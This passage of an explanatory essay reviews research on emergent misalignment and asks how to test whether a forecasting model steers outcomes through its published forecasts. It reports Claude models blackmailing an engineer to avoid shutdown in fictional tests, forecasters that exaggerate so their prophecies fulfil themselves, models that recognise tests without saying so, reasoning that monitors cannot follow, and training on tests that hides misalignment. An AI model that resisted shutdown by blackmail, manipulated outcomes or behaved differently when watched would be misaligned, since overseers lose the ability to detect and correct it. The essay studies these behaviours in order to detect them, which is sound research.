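Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions the effect would reach. Before any fine-tuning, they took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how close each one was to the harmful training data by comparing the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the two kinds of text. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

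So the bad behavior spread widely but became less common with distance from the training data. The correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the layer of each network that predicted best. Agreement between the scoring model and human raters was also only moderate, at about 0.6. But other layers gave similar results, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how the model would behave afterwards.

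Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning schedules, hoping to find a model that fitted the narrow data just as well without the broad change, but they found no strong example. In the underspecification experiments, changing the random seed could alter how a network behaved on unfamiliar inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training usually seems to produce the broad change.

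Surface features of the data can strongly affect misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely an artifact of response length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

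A single misalignment rate is also a crude measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviors separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in how they have changed. A low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behavior, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed harmful answers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Each prompt contained eight examples, presented either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents, with the same content and order in both formats. On financial questions, 32.4% of scorable answers were misaligned after the demonstrations and 0.7% after the documents. On sports questions, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. The Scientist AI design relies on a similar distinction when it converts human writing into records of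 who said what. The result makes that conversion look more promising, although a prompt is a much weaker influence than training.

### Good behavior that spreads, and good behavior that stays put

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied whether good behavior can spread from a narrow source, as bad behavior can. In an earlier test, Claude and other companies' models had faced fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training had mostly not rewarded such behavior by accident. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They concluded that in an unfamiliar situation, where the model could act through software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs in stories behave.

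They then tried several kinds of additional training and measured how often the model misbehaved on three tests of this kind:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model declining to misbehave | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
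| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, because the person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of it still matched the best result, which took 85 million. It also did better on a broader automated audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

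The good behavior therefore spread, but only from some kinds of data. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published by the same company seven months later, is less optimistic overall. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best on the failures they studied. They also caution that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

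Training a forecaster with a stop-gradient resembles training on correct demonstrations, the second row of the table. It gives the network the right number for each question but doesn't explain why it should report that number. This comparison is worrying because, in Claude's case, ten thousand correct demonstrations on very similar cases lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

### What carries over to a forecaster

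Langosco and colleagues give two necessary but not sufficient conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not later. A forecaster trained on historical records can meet both conditions, because aims that fit those records equally well can favour different forecasts once people read them. Which goal a network learns depends on which one its training produces more easily.

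These games are somewhat reassuring here, because the wrong goals were simpler than the right ones or led to reward more often. For example, going right is simpler than looking for a coin. In another of Langosco's games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests but learned to collect every key, even those they had no use for, because collecting keys had led to rewards in training. Steering has neither advantage under a stop-gradient, since it is more complex than reporting an estimate and no update rewards it.

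The agents had also learned to act on the world before testing, whereas a forecaster only outputs numbers. An agent that can cross a level to reach a coin can also cross it to reach a wall, so the change of goal required no new skill.

The remedy that worked in the games, however, does not transfer well to forecasters. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels helped because an agent that ran past the coin lost its reward. A forecaster that publishes 0.95 to the depositors who panic at 0.5 loses nothing, since the forecast comes true. The failure would also be harder to notice, because this forecaster would score better than an honest one that published 0.30. Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent scores badly in the new setting. They treat pursuing the correct objective by undesirable means as a separate problem, and their example is a prediction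 system that makes self-fulfilling prophecies.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples involves a system much closer to a pure predictor: Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights that predicts text. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. With none, it asked for information it already had. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher had no reward to pursue, but it still followed a rule that fitted every example and was wrong for the new case. This was a harmless habit copied from a pattern, and it is not evidence that a text predictor will start choosing its answers for their effects.

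An agent that cut down trees is closer to the bank example in a different way. Shah and colleagues rewarded it for each tree it cut, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so the reward did not distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly everything and spent a long period with almost no reward before it learned restraint. Its skill had taken it outside the conditions it had learned in. A newspaper's success could have the same effect. If its forecasts are accurate, more depositors will read them and react to them, and the reaction curve that was nearly flat during training will steepen.

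The forecaster's starting weights also matter. If developers fine-tune an existing language model, it could fall back on patterns from human writing, as Claude did. Asked an unfamiliar question about a fragile bank, it might answer as a reassuring central banker would. A predictor trained from random weights has no such character to fall back on unless its training data gave it one.

### Fixing the outcome and watching the forecast

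Analogies can't settle what a particular network does, so it has to be tested. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that experiments can test. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good as the one it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop, so she intends the growth. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbor's car in the process, intends the payment and not the loss of the car.

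The graphical condition for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, but Ward and colleagues usually take the diagram to represent the agent's own beliefs and utility. A network whose internal objective includes the real outcome can therefore intend to influence it, even though the diagram of its training has no path from its prediction through that outcome to the training objective.

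Nobody can read that internal diagram directly, so they also give a behavioral version, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behavior. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adopts the best policy for any change in its circumstances and departs from an alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. For example, when researchers placed the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

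For a forecaster, the tester would take the chance of a run that the forecast produces and then stipulate that the chance will stay there, whatever anyone publishes:

| Bank and forecaster | Forecast | Chance of a run | Forecast once that chance is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank, reports the fixed point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original bank, minimises its real loss | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
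| Original bank, reports the chance without a forecast | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Bank with the panic threshold, minimises its real loss | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The test works as hoped in the top two rows. The honest forecaster has no incentive to change its forecast, and the steering forecaster no longer has an incentive to exaggerate, so it reports the true chance.

In the third row, the test raises a false alarm. This forecaster changes its answer because the stipulation has changed the quantity it reports. The tester can avoid the false alarm by guaranteeing the outcome only for days when people read the forecast.

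The bottom row is a more serious failure, because the test clears a forecaster that steers. If a run is 95% likely regardless of the forecast, 0.95 is still the best forecast, so the forecaster's answer doesn't change. But by the definition of an instrumental control incentive, this forecaster does depend on its influence. If the depositors stayed as calm as they are after a low forecast, its expected loss would rise from 0.0475 to about 0.63. The intention test misses this because a forecast, unlike watering a plant, has to match the outcome as well as cause it. The test can detect forecasters that distort their answers but not ones that choose between accurate answers. Detecting the latter requires the earlier test with pairs of banks that have two fixed points each.

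Ward and colleagues also applied the behavioral test to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, it had intended the user to get help. The test gave a strange result for a request to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence shifted the balance between helpfulness and caution. A sentence added to guarantee an outcome also carries other information, which may be what changes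 the model's response.

### Asking the same question with and without readers

A simpler design is to ask a forecaster the same question twice, telling it once that a newspaper will print the forecast tomorrow and once that the forecast will stay sealed until the outcome is known. A forecaster with a counterfactual objective should give the same number both times.

A forecaster that reports fixed points may legitimately give different numbers for sealed and published forecasts. If the original bank's chance of a run without a forecast is 0.2, the forecaster would answer 0.2 when sealed and 0.5 when published. To distinguish this from steering, the tester can choose a bank whose depositors follow the same reaction curve but whose chance of a run without a forecast is 0.5. The honest answer is then 0.5 in both versions, while a forecaster that minimises its real loss answers 0.5 when sealed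 and 0 or 1 when published.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a related experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, correctly answered all 129 two-choice factual questions. When the researchers added a statement to the same questions that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. So a language model's answer to a factual question can depend on what the user says they will do with it.

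They then looked inside the network and found that features that respond to harm interacted with a feature associated with refusal, which stopped the network from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This mechanism seems simpler than a calculation of what the user would do next, and it probably comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a pure forecaster would not have undergone. The experiment is useful for studying forecasters because of its method, which uses paired questions to show that the answer changed and an intervention on the network to identify a cause.

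The same approach might work for the two-fixed-point bank, where behavior alone is hard to interpret. A tester could look for internal features that represent how readers will react, alter them, and see whether the forecast changes even though the honest answer should stay the same. OpenAI used a comparable procedure on a model with emergent misalignment caused by training on inaccurate health information. It compared completions that showed the bad behavior with completions that didn't, found the features that contributed most to the difference, and changed those features to check that the behavior changed too.

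Such findings may not transfer from one network to another. Earlier work had found similar "misalignment directions" in the activations of separately trained models, but Li and colleagues found this only when the models were trained on similar data. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77 in one model, while those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more.

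### What a clean result is worth

If a forecaster shows no steering on 300 paired questions, and those questions are a fair sample of a larger set, the tester can be 95% confident that the forecaster steers on fewer than 1% of that set. This result is little evidence about the kinds of question the tester left out, which are the ones that prompted the worry.

The forecaster may also respond differently because it is being tested. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used a tool for turning activations into readable text. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected signs of test recognition in more than 5% of cases. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned recognising a test in its written output. The tool gave false signals in about 4% of ordinary use, so a result just over 5% may mean little.

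Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he cites a decline in how well monitors can follow OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One response is to intervene on a model's awareness that it is being tested. The motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is an Anthropic experiment that altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counteract this awareness.

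A forecaster that chooses forecasts for their real effects could pass a test without working out that it was being tested. A question about an invented bank gives it nothing to influence, because no depositors will read the answer, so it would give its best estimate for the scenario, as an honest forecaster would. Only a question about a real event, with real readers, would reveal the difference. Testers would therefore have to publish some forecasts, presumably on matters where a self-fulfilling prophecy does little harm, such as attendance at a local event.

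Developers can also spoil a test by training on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They consider it risky to train directly on a test because doing so makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who adds paired bank questions to a forecaster's training set can no longer use those questions as evidence.

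Testers can learn how much a clean result means by trying the test on a forecaster that they know steers. They could train one network in a simulated town on the full Brier score, with the steering term left in, and a second with a stop-gradient. A clean result for the second network is evidence only if the test detects steering in the first. Even then, it may be weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues' failed transfer from insecure code to medical advice suggests that an internal signature of deliberate steering could be missing from a network that came to steer by accident.
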